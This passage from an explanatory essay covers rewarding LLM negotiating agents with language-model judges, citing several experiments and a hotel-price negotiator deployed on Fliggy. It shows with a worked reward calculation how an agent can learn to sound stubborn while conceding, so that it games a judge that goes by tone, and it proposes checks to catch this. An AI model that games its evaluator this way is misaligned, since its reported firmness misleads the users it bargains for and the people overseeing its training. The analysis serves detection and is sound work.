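A user could want a particular manner of speech or a particular way of bargaining. For the employee who asked Claude to bargain as an exasperated cowboy, the manner of speech was most of the request. But the working mother who wants a livable wage needs an agent that is stubborn about the salary, and tough talk alone won't help her. A persona prompt can also change both speech and bargaining at once. In Keluskar and colleagues' experiment, for example, the disagreeable agents closed almost no deals.

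Adding a reward for deals gives the agent more incentive to talk tough while making soft offers. Suppose an agent earns 1 if the judge calls it stubborn and another 1 for a deal. If it talks tough and holds firm, the judge always calls it stubborn and it gets a deal with probability p, for an average reward of 1 + p. If it talks tough and concedes, it always gets a deal and the judge still calls it stubborn with probability q, for an average of 1 + q. Conceding therefore earns more whenever q is greater than p. If the partner accepts firm demands half the time, the judge only has to call a conceding agent stubborn in slightly more than half of conversations for the agent to learn to sound stubborn and bargain softly.

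Prompt-to-line consistency could miss this, because each of the first seller's lines sounds stubborn on its own. Line-to-line consistency should catch it, since $50 and $45 can't both be her final offer, and the polite seller who never moves would still pass. Abdulhai and colleagues measured line-to-line consistency but didn't train on it. Sotopia-π's human ratings of both sides are a less direct clue, because a seller who keeps giving way should leave her partner unusually satisfied. The agreement rate in Anantaprayoon and colleagues' experiment measures how often the two sides agreed, but not which one moved.

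A negotiator that Alibaba's travel platform Fliggy deployed is better suited to such a check. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it to persuade hotel managers to change their prices. They wanted it to behave like a salesperson, but found that language models tend to apologise and accommodate too much. Their main reward comes from a model trained on human preferences. A language-model judge and a set of fixed rules can at most double this reward or reduce it to zero, so they can't turn a positive reward into a penalty.

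Fliggy tested the agent in 9,653 real conversations. The agent reached agreement on 25.3 percent of the prices it tried to negotiate, compared with 19.3 percent for the company's previous system. That system worked quite differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the judge's contribution. However, the agreement rates didn't depend on a judge to decide whether a hotel manager had agreed.

The success rate alone still can't show whether the agent bargained firmly, because conceding sooner would also raise it. Each negotiation has an ideal price and a range of acceptable ones, so Zeng and colleagues could measure how far the agent moved from its ideal price before the manager agreed, and compare that with how firm the agent sounded.

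Before any training, an experimenter could also test the judge on a set of negotiations, half with firm offers and half with soft ones, by rewriting each in both a tough and a friendly tone without changing the offers. A judge that went only by tone would be right about the offers half the time. In ordinary transcripts, where tone might match the offers nine times in ten, the same judge would be right 90 percent of the time.
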